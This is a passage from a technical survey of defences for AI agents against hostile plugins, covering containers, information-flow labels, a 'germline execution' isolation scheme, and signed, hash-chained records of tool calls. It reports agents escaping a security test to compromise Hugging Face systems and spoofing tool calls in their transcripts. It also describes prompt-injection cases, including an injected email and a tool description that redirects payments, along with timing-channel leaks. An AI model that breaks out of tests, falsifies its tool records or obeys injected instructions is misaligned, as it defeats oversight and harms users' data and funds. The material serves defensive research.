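Explaining more, the usual response, doesn't always help users judge requests. Yan's participants saw plain descriptions that included the data, recipient or amount involved, yet those in the group with rules still approved 17 of 23 requests to read private messages. *Let the Agent Do It?* also finds that more transparency doesn't always make oversight easier. It suggests that prompts should show whether the user can undo an action, which users may find easier to judge than the command itself.

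*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents ConLeash, software that turns an approval into a rule with limits. Later calls within those limits run automatically, and anything outside them brings a new prompt. In a study with 16 people, participants adopted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted blanket permission for a tool, and 15 preferred ConLeash. These results are encouraging for usability, but they don't establish that participants set the right limits. A rule that limits commands also can't show what "python3 setup.py" will do.

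## Containing hostile code inside a trusted plugin

A signature shows who published a plugin, but not what its code does. In 2024, releases of xz, a common compression library, turned out to contain a back door even though a maintainer had signed them.

Testing before installation catches only some of these cases. For *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built 52 signed releases of MCP servers that did their advertised job while hidden code leaked data. A static scan flagged one release after the researchers obfuscated the code, and a trial of three calls with decoy data flagged 28.

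Containment assumes that some hostile code will get through and limits what it can do. There are three layers:

| Layer | What it controls | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Confinement | The files, programs and network addresses a plugin can reach | Which data a request to a permitted address contains |
| Information-flow control | The data an agent may pass to each tool or recipient | What a plugin's code does with data it has already received |
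| Isolation of each call's data | The data that each running copy of a plugin receives | Whether a permitted action is harmful |

### Confining files, programs and destinations

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that runs each MCP server in its own container, without changes to the server's code. The server's manifest lists general capabilities, such as reading files or opening network connections. On the first run, the user fills in the details, such as which folder the server may read and which web address it may contact. The container then holds only the approved folders and environment variables, and a firewall blocks any address the user has not approved.

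One hostile server in the AgentBound tests posed as a Google Maps tool and replaced Google's address with another while it ran. AgentBound blocked the connection because the user had approved only Google's address. If the ClawHavoc weather tool had been an MCP server in an AgentBound container, its script would not have found OpenClaw's file of access keys.

The researchers had language models generate the manifests from the source code of 296 popular servers. They sent 96 of these manifests to the servers' developers and report that 80.9% were correct. However, 74% of the developers never replied, and the figure appears to rest on 21 clear verdicts, 17 of them positive. Two of the researchers also wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers, and 787 of 816 entries matched, which is stronger evidence. Most of the mismatches were missing capabilities, which stop a function from working but don't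 give the server extra access.

The container added about 90 to 430 milliseconds to a server's startup and less than one millisecond to each later operation. Its protection depends on Docker and the Linux kernel, so a flaw in either could let a plugin escape. AgentBound also installs the server's package before it closes the network, and npm packages can run code during installation, so a hostile package would briefly have open internet access. This is dangerous if the approved folders are already in the container.

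ToolHive, an open-source platform, already provides this kind of isolation by running MCP servers in containers without local credentials. Help Net Security's *ToolHive* (2026) notes that identity checks and audit logs take more work because a company has to connect the platform to its own login and monitoring systems. Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, released as open source in May 2026, enforces its limits on files, programs and destinations from inside the Linux kernel. It uses eBPF, the feature that SkillDetonate uses to observe system calls, and can reapply the policy on every call.

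These systems confine MCP servers. A skill that contains only instructions has no separate process to put in a container, because the agent carries out the instructions with its own tools. To confine such a skill, the user has to confine the whole agent.

Data can also leak through a permitted destination. *Anthropic Just Made the Case for MCP Gateways* (nate, 2026), a post from a company that sells such gateways, reports that Anthropic disclosed an incident in which data left its Cowork agent through api.anthropic.com, Anthropic's own address, which was on the list of permitted destinations. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits outgoing email, where an injected instruction can put sensitive data in a plausible message.

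Per-call permissions don't solve this problem either. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (2026) tested them with unmodified MCP servers and found that such permissions can't detect sensitive content in an ordinary argument to an authorised destination. Bühler and colleagues likewise state that AgentBound can't stop an attack that stays within the declared policy. In one of their tests, a clock tool's description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server. The clock tool itself did nothing forbidden, so AgentBound didn't stop the attack.

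### Labelling the agent's data

Information-flow control labels data and checks the labels before the agent passes the data on. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses two kinds of label. Integrity labels record whether data comes from a trusted source, and confidentiality labels record who may see it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains an instruction to forward private messages to an outsider. FIDES labels the email as untrusted and, once the model has read it, treats everything in the model's context as untrusted. The policy then forbids the agent to send mail to an outside address, so FIDES can block the forwarding without having to identify the instruction as an attack.

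A confidentiality label can be a set of permitted readers. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a text based on both:

{Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ben, Carla} = {Ben}

With labels alone, every untrusted text an agent read would restrict its later calls, and the agent would soon be unable to take most actions. FIDES therefore stores such text in a variable that the model can pass to a tool without reading. If the agent needs a fact from the text, a separate model without tools extracts it in a fixed format, which leaves little room for hidden instructions.

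Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with prompt-injection attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. Under policy enforcement, it also completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1. Without policy checks, the variables and the extra model reduced task completion by 6.3%.

CaMeL separates planning from reading more strictly. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, one model writes a plan using only the user's request, and a second model without tools reads the untrusted data. An interpreter then runs the plan, records where each piece of data came from and checks each tool call against the policy before making it. A document with a false recipient address can't change the plan, and the interpreter can refuse to send private data to that address.

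Both systems monitor what the agent sends to a plugin and what the plugin returns. They label each reply as if it depended only on the current call, but a hostile plugin can remember earlier calls. Aun and colleagues tested this on CaMeL with a tool that received a private email in its first call and repeated the text in its second reply. CaMeL labelled that reply as public and allowed the agent to send it to an untrusted recipient, although it blocked the agent from sending the original email there.

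The test worked only because the researchers had declared the tool free of side effects. Otherwise, CaMeL's default policy blocked the tool's first call. The researchers did not test FIDES because they had no access to its code, although Costa and colleagues, who designed it, link to a public repository with a tutorial. They also designed FIDES for hostile data, not hostile plugins, and assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy.

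### Two leaks through a permitted address

Aun and colleagues illustrate the remaining problem with a signed plugin that extracts text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside text-recognition service at ocr.example. The user's company allows this service to see invoices but not salary sheets.

If the agent gives the plugin a salary sheet in one call, hidden code can leak it in a later call. The code keeps a copy in memory and adds it to a request that sends an invoice. The address is permitted, the signature is valid, and the reply gets the invoice's label. Restarting the plugin before every call would prevent this leak.

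Restarting doesn't help if a single call needs both documents. For example, the agent may ask the plugin to annotate the invoice using the salary sheet as a reference. The agent is allowed to see both, so the call is legitimate, but hidden code in the plugin can add the salary sheet to the request it sends to the text-recognition service.

### Germline execution step by step

Aun and colleagues propose germline execution, which prevents both leaks by controlling what data the plugin's code receives. Each document, or item, x has a set of labels ℓ(x), and each destination d has a clearance c(d), which is also a set of labels. The item may reach the destination exactly when

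ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d)

that is, when the clearance includes every label on the item. An item without labels is public and may go anywhere. The same rule applies to whoever receives the plugin's answer, which is usually the agent. In the example, it gives these results:

| Recipient | Clearance | Invoice, {finance} | Salary sheet, {hr} |
|---|---|---|---|
| ocr.example | {finance} | Allowed | Blocked |
| Agent | {finance, hr} | Allowed | Allowed |

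A document that combined the two would have the labels {finance, hr}. It could not go to ocr.example, because {finance, hr} is not a subset of {finance}.

At installation, the host checks the signature and starts the plugin in a confined process called the germline. This process loads the code and runs its startup routine but never receives user data. For the call that needs both documents, the software then does the following:

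1. It groups the recipients by the items they may see. The text-recognition service may see only the invoice, while the agent may see both documents, so the call needs two copies of the plugin.
2. It checks that the germline has no channel through which data could enter or pass between copies, such as an open pipe or shared writable memory. If it finds one, it refuses to run the plugin.
3. It creates the first copy from the germline and gives it the invoice. The copy also receives the salary sheet's file name, but the file is empty.
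4. A broker, the trusted program that handles all the plugin's network requests, sends the first copy's request to ocr.example and records the request and the reply. The software then discards the first copy and its answer.
5. It creates the second copy from the germline and gives it both documents.
6. The second copy also tries to contact ocr.example, but the broker never sends this request. If it matches the recorded one, the broker supplies the recorded reply. If it differs, the broker supplies a placeholder and records the mismatch.
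7. The second copy returns its answer to the agent, labelled to cover all the data it received. The software then discards this copy too.

Hidden code can't leak the salary sheet to the service, because the first copy doesn't have the sheet and the second has no way to send it there. In the earlier scenario with two separate calls, the copy that had the salary sheet no longer exists when the agent sends the invoice.

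The software always creates a copy for every destination in the plugin's signed manifest, even if the plugin doesn't contact that destination in the current call. If the software waited to create a restricted copy until the copy with all the data tried to contact the destination, hidden code could attempt contact only when a certain bit of a secret was 1. The arrival of a request would then reveal that bit. When the researchers tested this design, which needs fewer copies, the service at the destination recovered all 64 bits of a secret in 64 calls. With copies for all declared destinations, the service got no information about the secret.

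Two services can need separate copies of the plugin even when both are allowed to see the same data. Suppose a call contains only public data and uses two services, one cleared for finance data and the other for a confidential project. The first service's reply could contain financial information it had received earlier, and a shared copy of the plugin could pass this on to the second service.

Many legitimate plugins need to keep data between calls, such as a login token. Since the software discards every copy of the plugin, the broker stores this data outside it. The broker keeps a separate store for each clearance level and records the labels of all the data used to produce each entry. If a plugin saves salary data and later uses that store in a call with only public inputs, its answer still gets the label {hr}. A system like CaMeL or FIDES can then block the answer's publication.

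### What the proof guarantees

The researchers prove that the requests a destination receives can depend on only five things. In a slightly simplified form of their notation:

Requests(d) = F(m, X_d, σ_d, τ, R_d)

Here, m is the public information about the call, X_d is the set of items that d may see, and σ_d is the stored state available to d's copy. The broker chooses τ, a clock time and a random seed, without looking at the data. R_d stands for the permitted replies. F can be any program, including one the attacker wrote. The contents of the salary sheet aren't among the inputs for ocr.example, so they can't affect what it receives.

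The proof starts from the fact that only d's own copy can send anything to d. That copy starts from a process without user data, and everything it then receives is on the list. A program's output depends only on its starting state and its inputs, so the requests can't contain user data that isn't on the list. This holds even if the plugin encrypts or disguises its requests, because the proof doesn't depend on recognising a leak.

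The guarantee depends on five assumptions:

- Each copy can communicate only through the broker, apart from signals in the timing of its actions.
- The germline contains no user data.
- The kernel, the broker, the signature check and the label policy all work correctly.
- The function name, its arguments and the names of the items are public.
- The system treats a service's reply as if it contained everything that service may see.

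The assumption about public arguments is easy to violate. If the agent types a salary into a search query instead of attaching it as a labelled item, every copy receives the salary. A revealing file name has the same effect.

The timing exclusion is also a weakness. In tests, one copy could signal to another running in parallel through timing at about 38 to 48 bits per second. Running the copies one after another reduced this to at most 0.61 bits per second. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would still take only about seven minutes.

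### A violation that others can replay

A mismatch between two copies' requests suggests a leak, but an honest plugin's requests might also differ if they include the time or a random number. The broker therefore gives all copies the same frozen clock and random seed. An honest plugin that used both the time and random numbers caused a false alarm in all 20 test runs without this measure and in none with it.

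To find the cause of a mismatch, the system runs the plugin again in two ways. The control run repeats the exact conditions of the copy that served the destination. The probe run differs only by including the contents of the items that the destination may not see. In the example, the control run receives only the invoice, and the probe run also receives the salary sheet.

| Control run | Probe run | Conclusion |
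|---|---|---|
| Always matches the original request | Differs every time | The request depends on forbidden data, so the plugin violates the rule |
| Always matches | Always matches | The mismatch came from stored state or replies, which isn't proof of a violation |
| Differs | Any result | The plugin uses a source of randomness that the broker doesn't control |

The researchers call a record of the first outcome a witness. It contains the plugin release's digest, the stored state, the replies and both series of requests. Anyone who has the release and the documents can repeat the two runs. In the tests, a witness was 7,450 bytes and the check took about 0.35 seconds.

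A witness is proof only for a plugin that always gives the same output for the same inputs, so the frozen clock and seed must cover every source of randomness the plugin uses. The prototype controls these sources in Python but not in native code, so hostile code can read the processor's cycle counter to make a mismatch harder to prove. Reading the counter doesn't let it leak the data, because the protection against disclosure doesn't depend on the frozen clock.

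The witness also doesn't prove that a disclosure took place, because the broker never sent the second copy's request. It may contain the data it concerns, so the salary sheet in the example could go only to a checker allowed to see it.

Many attacks leave no evidence, because a call that needs only one copy gives the system nothing to compare. Germline execution prevents leaks from one call to a later one, but usually without producing evidence. Across 153 attack runs, the system recorded only 12 mismatches, which came from four plugin releases. Replay confirmed violations by three of the four.

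The system also keeps a penalty score for each release and suspends the release when its score reaches 2,000 points. An unexplained mismatch adds 250 points, and the score halves every 50 calls. A confirmed violation adds 2,000 points if the publisher declared that the plugin always behaves the same way given the same inputs. An attacker can reset the score by publishing an update, so suspension cannot replace isolation.

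### How the protection performed

Aun and colleagues used five MCP servers for the main test, covering documents, databases, web access, code checking and mail. They combined their hostile releases into 51 attack cases and ran each case three times. Every protected document contained a new random marker, and test servers recorded all the data they received. A separate program counted a disclosure if a marker reached a recipient that wasn't cleared for it.

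| Protection | Runs with a disclosure, out of 153 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check and pinned publisher key | 114 | 74.5% |
| The above and labels on replies | 108 | 70.6% |
| The above and confinement | 51 | 33.3% |
| The above and a new process for every call | 15 | 9.8% |
| Germline execution with one copy per call | 9 | 5.9% |
| Full germline execution | 0 | 0% |

Confinement reduced leaks more than any other single addition, and starting a new process for every call removed most of the remaining ones. Only the full system, which gives each group of recipients its own copy, had no detected disclosures. The plugins were responsible for the leaks in 108 of the 114 runs in the first row, and the agent itself passed on protected data in the other six.

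The percentages don't predict how often real attacks would succeed, because the researchers wrote the attacks and chose the mix. The 153 runs cover only 51 cases, each run three times. The program that looked for markers could decode several common formats but might have missed an encrypted marker, so the assurance for such cases comes from the proof rather than the measurement.

The researchers also had a language model generate variants of a hostile note-reading tool, and kept the 91 that worked normally and leaked data when nothing stopped them. A list of permitted destinations stopped all 71 variants that sent data to an attacker's host, but none of the 20 that sent it to a permitted host. Its overall success rate of 78% therefore depends on the proportion of attacks that use a permitted host. With full germline execution, the researchers detected no disclosure by any of the 91 variants.

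The comparison with Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic used a session of six calls. With its kernel controls active, MCPGuard-Dynamic blocked a direct transfer to an unlisted host in every trial. But a plugin that kept documents from earlier calls leaked them through the permitted text-recognition service in all three trials under each of the seven configurations. Germline execution prevented this leak in all three of its trials. MCPGuard-Dynamic worked as intended, since it is designed to control where a process may connect, not which documents the process sends. The researchers suggest using both systems together, but they haven't measured the combination.

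A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds in the main speed test, which was 2 to 28 times faster than starting a new process. A call with three copies took 97 milliseconds, about as long as starting one new process. In a normal session of 33 calls, 31 needed one copy and two needed two. The researchers also ran four official MCP servers without changing their code. All 780 calls returned the same results as before, apart from the current time. On a smaller machine, the median time per call rose from 1–18 milliseconds to 39–110 milliseconds, which is still short compared with the seconds an agent typically needs for a task.

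### Remote servers, harmful commands and wrong labels

The operator of a remote MCP server runs the code on their own machine, so the user's host can't create copies of it. Germline execution therefore has to label the server's reply as if it contained everything the server was ever allowed to see. In a test, this stopped a remote server from leaking two markers that ordinary labels had missed. It also blocked all three public posts based on replies from an honest server, while ordinary labels blocked one.

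Local plugins may need changes too. A plugin that keeps notes in memory loses them after every call unless its developer moves them to the broker's store. The prototype supports only Python servers on Linux. It also assumes one user per installation and doesn't limit how much memory a copy can use.

The guarantee doesn't cover harmful commands. If a plugin is allowed to contact a company's database, hidden code in the plugin can send a command to delete every invoice. The command contains no confidential data, so the rule ℓ(x) ⊆ c(d) doesn't forbid it. Preventing this requires a separate control on actions, such as human approval or a database account that doesn't have permission to delete.

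Germline execution also depends on correct data labels and clearances. If an employee files the salary sheet under "finance", the first copy receives it along with the invoice, and hidden code can send both to the text-recognition service. The proof still holds, because it guarantees only that data is protected according to its labels. The plugin's publisher has no control over the labels, so the organisation that uses the plugin must label each protected document and decide what every outside service may see.

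## Recording plugin activity as evidence others can check

A plugin that stays within its permissions and data labels can still delete every invoice in a database. The company then has to find out which plugin sent the command, and may have to prove this to a customer, an insurer or a court. The company's own logs are often enough to identify the plugin but not to prove it to outsiders.

### Logs, traces and evidence records

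Suppose the bookkeeping skill with the altered bank details leads an agent to pay €480 to a fraudster, and the company claims the loss from its insurer. The company's first source of evidence is the operator's log, a list of events that its own software wrote to its own storage. The company's staff can both search and edit this log.

A trace links the steps that served one request, even if they ran in different programs or at different companies. Here it could connect the user's request to close the month with the skill's script, the call to the payment tool and the bank's reply. Each program reports its own steps, normally without a signature, so the insurer would have to trust every program.

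An evidence record is a signed record of a tool call that the insurer can check without trusting the company. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) argues that agents will need such records as they act more often across company boundaries, because a log is only as trustworthy as the party who kept it. The insurer could also check a payment with the bank, but there may be no second source if a plugin deletes a file or leaks a document.

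The agent shouldn't be able to write or edit these records either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) cites an independent review of the incident that found "tool-call spoofing" in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. So the host should create each record from the call it actually sends, and store the record where neither the agent nor its plugins can change it.

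### What to record about each call

A useful record needs at least these fields:

| Field | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Plugin digest | Which exact version ran, and is it a known malicious release? |
| Tool name | Which of the plugin's functions did the agent call? |
| Digest of the arguments | Is the request that someone now presents the one the agent sent? |
| Digest of the result | Is this the answer the plugin returned? |
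| Policy decision and policy digest | Did the host allow, block or redact the call, and under which rules? |
| Approver | Which person, service or policy file authorised the call? |
| Model version | Which model chose the action? |
| Time | Did the call come before or after an update or a password change? |
| Parent step | Which request or earlier call led to this one? |

For a remote MCP server, the host can record the server's address and the digest of its tool list in place of a plugin digest. Servers should also send their name and version with each result, but a hostile server can give itself any name. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that the protocol doesn't verify the name or version and that nobody should base security decisions on them.

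The model version can also be misleading, because a host may request a model by a general name and the provider then chooses a dated version. Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, use separate fields for the model requested and the model actually used. An investigator needs the second field to repeat the call.

As in Metere's scheme, the host should log each plugin call before and after it runs, using the same identifier for both entries. If the host logs only afterward, a crash can leave a completed action, such as a payment, unrecorded. If it logs only beforehand, the record shows the attempt but not whether it succeeded. After a timeout, the host should record "outcome unknown", since the payment may have gone through even though no reply arrived.

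### How the July 2026 release changed MCP

Under the previous version of MCP, a remote server could open a session and give the client an identifier to include in every later request. The client then had to keep using the same copy of the server, or all copies had to share session data. The 28 July 2026 release removed these protocol sessions. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), every request now carries its own protocol version and a list of the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can handle it.

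Successive requests can therefore go to different copies of the server, so no single copy receives the whole interaction. Siddique concludes that evidence should be attached to each call rather than reconstructed from a session afterwards. That makes sense for the server's side, but the host can still record every MCP call it sends, and so can a gateway (a program that all the calls pass through). Evidence for each call is more useful when the parties don't trust that host or gateway, or when an outsider should see only one call.

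In the new version, a server that needs to remember something between calls gives the model an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), a tool creates a shopping basket and returns a "basket_id", which the model uses to add an item. If the host records only one digest for all the arguments, investigators can't see that the two calls concern the same basket, so the host should record such identifiers separately.

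Retries can also make the records misleading. If the connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client has to send the request again under a new request number. The server may already have made the payment, so the retry could pay the supplier twice, and someone reading the records could mistake the two requests for two separate decisions. The host can prevent this misreading by giving the action its own identifier and recording it with every retry.

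The same identifier helps when a tool needs confirmation, for example before deleting three files. The server now returns its question as a result, and the client repeats the original call with the user's answer attached, so the two requests belong to one action. Servers may send such questions only while processing a request, so the host can trace every prompt to the call that caused it.

### Following a request with a trace

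The July release also specified how MCP messages carry trace information, adopting the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) format Trace Context. According to the Model Context Protocol proposal for this change, several implementations already did this, and the purpose was to stop others from choosing different field names.

The main field is called traceparent. The specification gives this example:

00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01

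The first two digits are the version of the format. The next 32 characters identify the whole trace, and the 16 after that identify the step that sent the request. The final 01 indicates that the sender may have recorded the step. Tracing tools call the record of one step a span, and they build a trace as follows:

1. The host creates a trace identifier when the user makes a request.
2. When the agent calls a tool, the host creates a span for the call and sends both identifiers to the MCP server in traceparent.
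3. The server creates its own span and records the host's span as its parent.
4. If the server queries a database, it passes on the same trace identifier, but with the identifier of its own span.
5. Each program sends its spans to a collector, which uses the parent identifiers to arrange them in a tree.

For the bookkeeping skill, the tree would have the user's request at the top and the bank transfer several levels below it. An engineer could then see which call came just before the transfer and how long each step took.

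MCP doesn't require traces, but any trace fields must follow the W3C format. A hostile server can ignore these fields, or report false steps under the correct trace identifier. Many operators keep only a sample of their traces to save storage, which works for measuring speed but not for proving that a particular call took place.

Skills are harder to trace than MCP servers. If the agent runs a script from a skill and the script opens a network connection, the connection won't appear in the trace unless the script or the host reports it. A gateway will also miss the connection, because it records only the calls that pass through it. To trace a skill's activity, an operator has to combine the host's record of the files and commands the skill used with monitoring by the operating system.

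### The unfinished OpenTelemetry conventions

Programs from different vendors also need common names for what they record. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a widely used format for sending traces and a set of naming conventions. Its conventions for generative AI define spans for steps such as creating an agent, planning, and running a tool. It also has conventions for MCP clients and servers.

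These conventions aren't stable yet. In June 2026, the project moved them to a separate repository, as OpenTelemetry's *Moved* confirms. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the new repository still had no official release as of 21 August and that all its generative AI conventions were marked "Development". Wang writes for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway that exports OpenTelemetry data, but Rubinlake's *OpenTelemetry for GenAI Observability* describes the same status.

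Two products can both support OpenTelemetry but use different field names. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* called for existing tools to keep producing the same version of the conventions by default and to offer the newest names as an option. This prevents an update from breaking an operator's searches, but it also keeps old names in use. Operators should store the version of the conventions with each trace, or they may be unable to interpret it years later.

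The MCP release has already made some of the names out of date. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* lists four attributes that predate the release: the method, the protocol version, the resource address and the session identifier. Operators who group calls by session identifier need a different field for servers that use the new protocol. None of the four identifies the server's code, so an operator who wants the plugin's digest in the trace has to add a field for it.

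### A hash chain over ten records

A host can make later changes to its records detectable by linking them in a hash chain. For each record r(i), it computes a value from the record and the previous value:

h(i) = SHA-256(h(i−1) || r(i))

The sign || means that the host joins the two sequences of bytes, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. Real SHA-256 values have 64 characters, so the following example replaces SHA-256 with a simpler rule. The host multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the amount of the payment, and keeps the last three digits. The records are ten payments by the bookkeeping skill, and h(0) is 0. In the last column, the company has changed payment 4 from €480 to €4,800 to claim a larger loss.

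| Record | Payment | Original chain value | Chain value after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €120 | 120 | 120 |
| 2 | €35 | 875 | 875 |
| 3 | €260 | 385 | 385 |
| 4 | €480, changed to €4,800 | 175 | 495 |
| 5 | €75 | 300 | 540 |
| 6 | €310 | 410 | 90 |
| 7 | €90 | 960 | 720 |
| 8 | €45 | 765 | 85 |
| 9 | €600 | 955 | 195 |
| 10 | €150 | 835 | 515 |

For the original record 4, the calculation is 7 × 385 + 480 = 3,175, which leaves 175. With the false amount, it is 7 × 385 + 4,800 = 7,495, which leaves 495. Payments 5 to 10 are the same in both versions, but their chain values all differ because each depends on the value before it.

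The simple rule isn't secure, because a forger could also change payment 5 from €75 to €835, which would bring the fifth value back to 300 and leave the rest of the chain unchanged. SHA-256 prevents this kind of compensating change in practice.

If the company changes record 4 but leaves the stored chain values alone, the insurer can find the error by recalculating the chain. But the company can also recalculate the chain and replace the stored values. The version ending in 515 is as consistent as the one ending in 835, so an insurer who sees only the finished chain can't tell which is the original.

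To detect the forgery, the insurer needs a chain value from record 4 or later that it received before the change. Suppose the company's host automatically sent the insurer the seventh value, 960, on the day of the seventh payment. The forged chain has 720 in that position. The third value would not help, because it is 385 in both versions.

Deleting records from the end is even easier, because the company doesn't have to recalculate anything. If it removes records 8 to 10, the other seven still form a valid chain that ends in 960, the value the insurer holds. The insurer would notice the loss only if it also had the eighth, ninth or tenth value and its position in the chain.

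Records made after the latest value held elsewhere can therefore be rewritten. A host that sends out a value after every 100 records leaves up to 99 recent ones unprotected. It could send values far more often, because each is only 32 bytes and reveals nothing useful about the payments. The recipient can be a customer, an independent timestamp service or a public transparency log like those for plugin signatures. A signature can't replace this step if the company controls the signing key, because it could also sign a forged chain.

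The chain also can't reveal a call that nobody recorded. Metere's comparison of the log with the actual changes can reveal unrecorded changes to files and other things the host can inspect, but not data that a plugin secretly sent elsewhere.

### What a valid signature leaves open

Kainan and Hershman propose signed statements that connect an agent's work to its outcome. In software development, the outcome is a commit. The statement contains the commit's digest, the digests of the logs from every agent session that contributed to it, the models and hosts used, and the person responsible. It may also list the tools. The statement uses the same in-toto format as build provenance, so existing software can check the signature.

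Kainan and Hershman point out that a valid statement may still omit a session or contain a false claim. Someone can also delete the whole statement. Their design handles deletion with a gate that refuses to release a commit if its statement is missing or fails the check. Such a gate can't stop an email that the agent has already sent, so the host would have to require the first record entry before making the call that sends it. Kainan and Hershman describe the system's components but report no results from using it.

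Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, offers a way to decide what a piece of evidence can prove. Each source has a fixed list of properties that it may establish, and anything else it claims doesn't count:

trusted properties = claimed properties ∩ properties the source may establish

Suppose the insurer wants proof that the agent sent €480 and that a person approved it. The host's record includes both claims, but the insurer accepts the host as a source only for the call and its amount. The intersection is the call and the amount, so the approval remains unproven. To prove it, the company would need another record, such as a confirmation the approver signed on their own phone. Koch also requires that no accepted evidence contradict the claim, so a successful check can't override a failed one.

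The properties are still reliable only if the rules for assigning them are correct. If the insurer wrongly lists the host as a source for human approval, the method will accept a false approval.

### Hardware attestation with Confidential MCP

An operator who controls the host can change its software, its signing key and its records. Some processors protect against this with a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory the processor encrypts. The operating system and its administrator cannot read or alter the code running inside it or that code's data. The processor can also sign an attestation of the code running there.

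Confidential MCP uses this protection for a gateway between the agent and its tools. Siddique promotes an open-source implementation called cMCP, and he is also the first author of TRACE, the draft format that cMCP uses for its signed records. It works as follows:

1. The operator loads the gateway and a written policy into the trusted execution environment.
2. The processor measures the gateway, which means that it computes digests of the code. The attestation also includes a digest of the policy.
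3. The processor signs the attestation with a key that the outsider can trace to the chip maker's published keys.
4. The agent sends each tool call to the gateway, which allows it, blocks it or redacts part of it according to the policy.
5. The gateway adds the tool and the decision to a chain of records inside the protected environment.
6. The gateway signs a record of these entries and releases it.

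The insurer can check the result offline by verifying the processor's signature, comparing the code and policy digests with those of the approved versions, and then verifying the gateway's record. The attestation must also cover the key that signed the record. Otherwise, the operator could combine a genuine attestation with records from a different program.

By default, cMCP signs one record per gateway session, which is not the same as an MCP protocol session. Operators can instead choose a signed record for each call. This is better for the insurer, which can then check one payment without seeing the others. Each call's record also exists as soon as the call ends, whereas an operator might shut down the machine before a session record is created.

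cMCP is a developer preview. Its developers have tested the verifier with genuine attestations from an AMD processor on Microsoft's cloud and an Intel processor on Google's. The software can also run without special hardware, but its records then have no protection from the operator, so a verifier must reject them when it requires hardware evidence.

#### What the attestation doesn't cover

The attestation covers the gateway but not yet the tool server. If the gateway allows a call to a payment tool, the record can prove that decision, but not that the server paid the right account. cMCP's developers plan to extend attestation to tool servers. Even then, an attested server could contain a back door, because the processor measures the code but doesn't check whether it is safe.

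It also doesn't prove that the policy was reasonable. If a policy permits every payment, the insurer will still see matching digests for the approved version and the one that ran. Someone has to read the policy to judge that.

The gateway also can't record a call that bypasses it. If a skill's script contacts a server directly, the signed records may include every call made through the gateway and still omit the attack. The operator needs to confine the agent so that it can reach its tools only through the gateway. An outsider also needs evidence of that confinement, because the gateway's attestation doesn't cover the rest of the network.

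Physical attacks are a more basic problem. Siddique notes that TEE.fail, a research attack, extracted attestation keys from fully updated AMD and Intel systems using equipment costing less than $1,000, placed between the memory and the rest of the machine. An attacker with such a key can sign a false attestation that code ran in the protected environment.

This matters most when the operator owns the machine, because the insurer doesn't want to have to trust the operator. If the gateway runs at a large cloud provider, the operator normally has no physical access, but the insurer then has to trust the provider not to carry out the attack or allow it. Hardware attestation reduces the number of parties who could falsify the record but doesn't eliminate them all.

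### Complete records and private contents

The most complete record would contain every prompt, argument and result. Kainan and Hershman recommend session logs of this kind, including the model's written reasoning. Such logs help explain an agent's behaviour, but they also put passwords, salary data and private messages in one place, where a thief or a curious employee could read them.

By contrast, OpenTelemetry records the full content of prompts, answers and tool calls only if the operator turns this on, according to its *Inside the LLM Call*. This default is sensible for everyday monitoring, but after a data leak, the trace may show that a plugin sent a message without showing what was in it.

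As a compromise, the host can put a digest of the arguments in the signed record and keep the arguments themselves in a separate store with stricter access. In a dispute, the company gives the insurer the arguments for one payment, and the insurer checks that they match the digest.

A plain digest can still reveal a short secret. Suppose a call contains only an employee's known name and an annual salary between €20,000 and €200,000 in whole euros. There are 180,001 possible calls, and a computer that tries a million digests per second would find the right one in less than a fifth of a second. To prevent this, the host adds a long random value, called a salt, before computing the digest:

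c = SHA-256(salt || arguments)

The host stores the digest c in the record and keeps the salt with the arguments. Anyone who receives the salt and arguments can check them against c, but someone who has only c can't test guesses about the arguments, because they would also have to guess the salt. If the host uses a separate salt and digest for each argument, the company can reveal the amount of a payment while keeping the employee's name private.

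This arrangement also lets the company delete personal data. Because the hash chain contains salted digests instead of the arguments themselves, the company can delete the arguments and the salt without breaking the chain. It can then no longer prove what the arguments were, so before deleting them it has to estimate how long a dispute might take to arise. A plugin that stays inactive for months may cause harm after the company has deleted the evidence of its early calls.

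Digests also can't be searched, so if a customer asks whether any plugin received their home address, investigators would need to search the original text. The remaining fields can be sensitive too. Even without the arguments, a record that an employee's agent used a tool for booking cancer screenings, with the date and time, reveals a great deal about the employee. Trace identifiers can also let an outside server connect several calls to one request, so hosts should limit which trace fields they send to third parties.

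Confidential MCP lets an outsider verify a policy decision without seeing the data behind it. The insurer can confirm that an approved set of rules allowed the payment, but someone it trusts has to read the invoice to check whether those rules missed something in it.

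## Diagnosing which component caused a fault

An investigator with good records may know what an agent did but not why the result was wrong. Diagnosis means assigning the fault to one of six components: the model, the plugin's code, the plugin's instructions, outside content that the plugin brought in, the agent host, or the user's configuration.

Suppose a user asks an agent which invoices from the supplier Meyer GmbH are unpaid. The agent calls a search tool from a bookkeeping plugin and answers that there are none, although there are three. Any of the six could be at fault:

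| Component | Possible fault |
|---|---|
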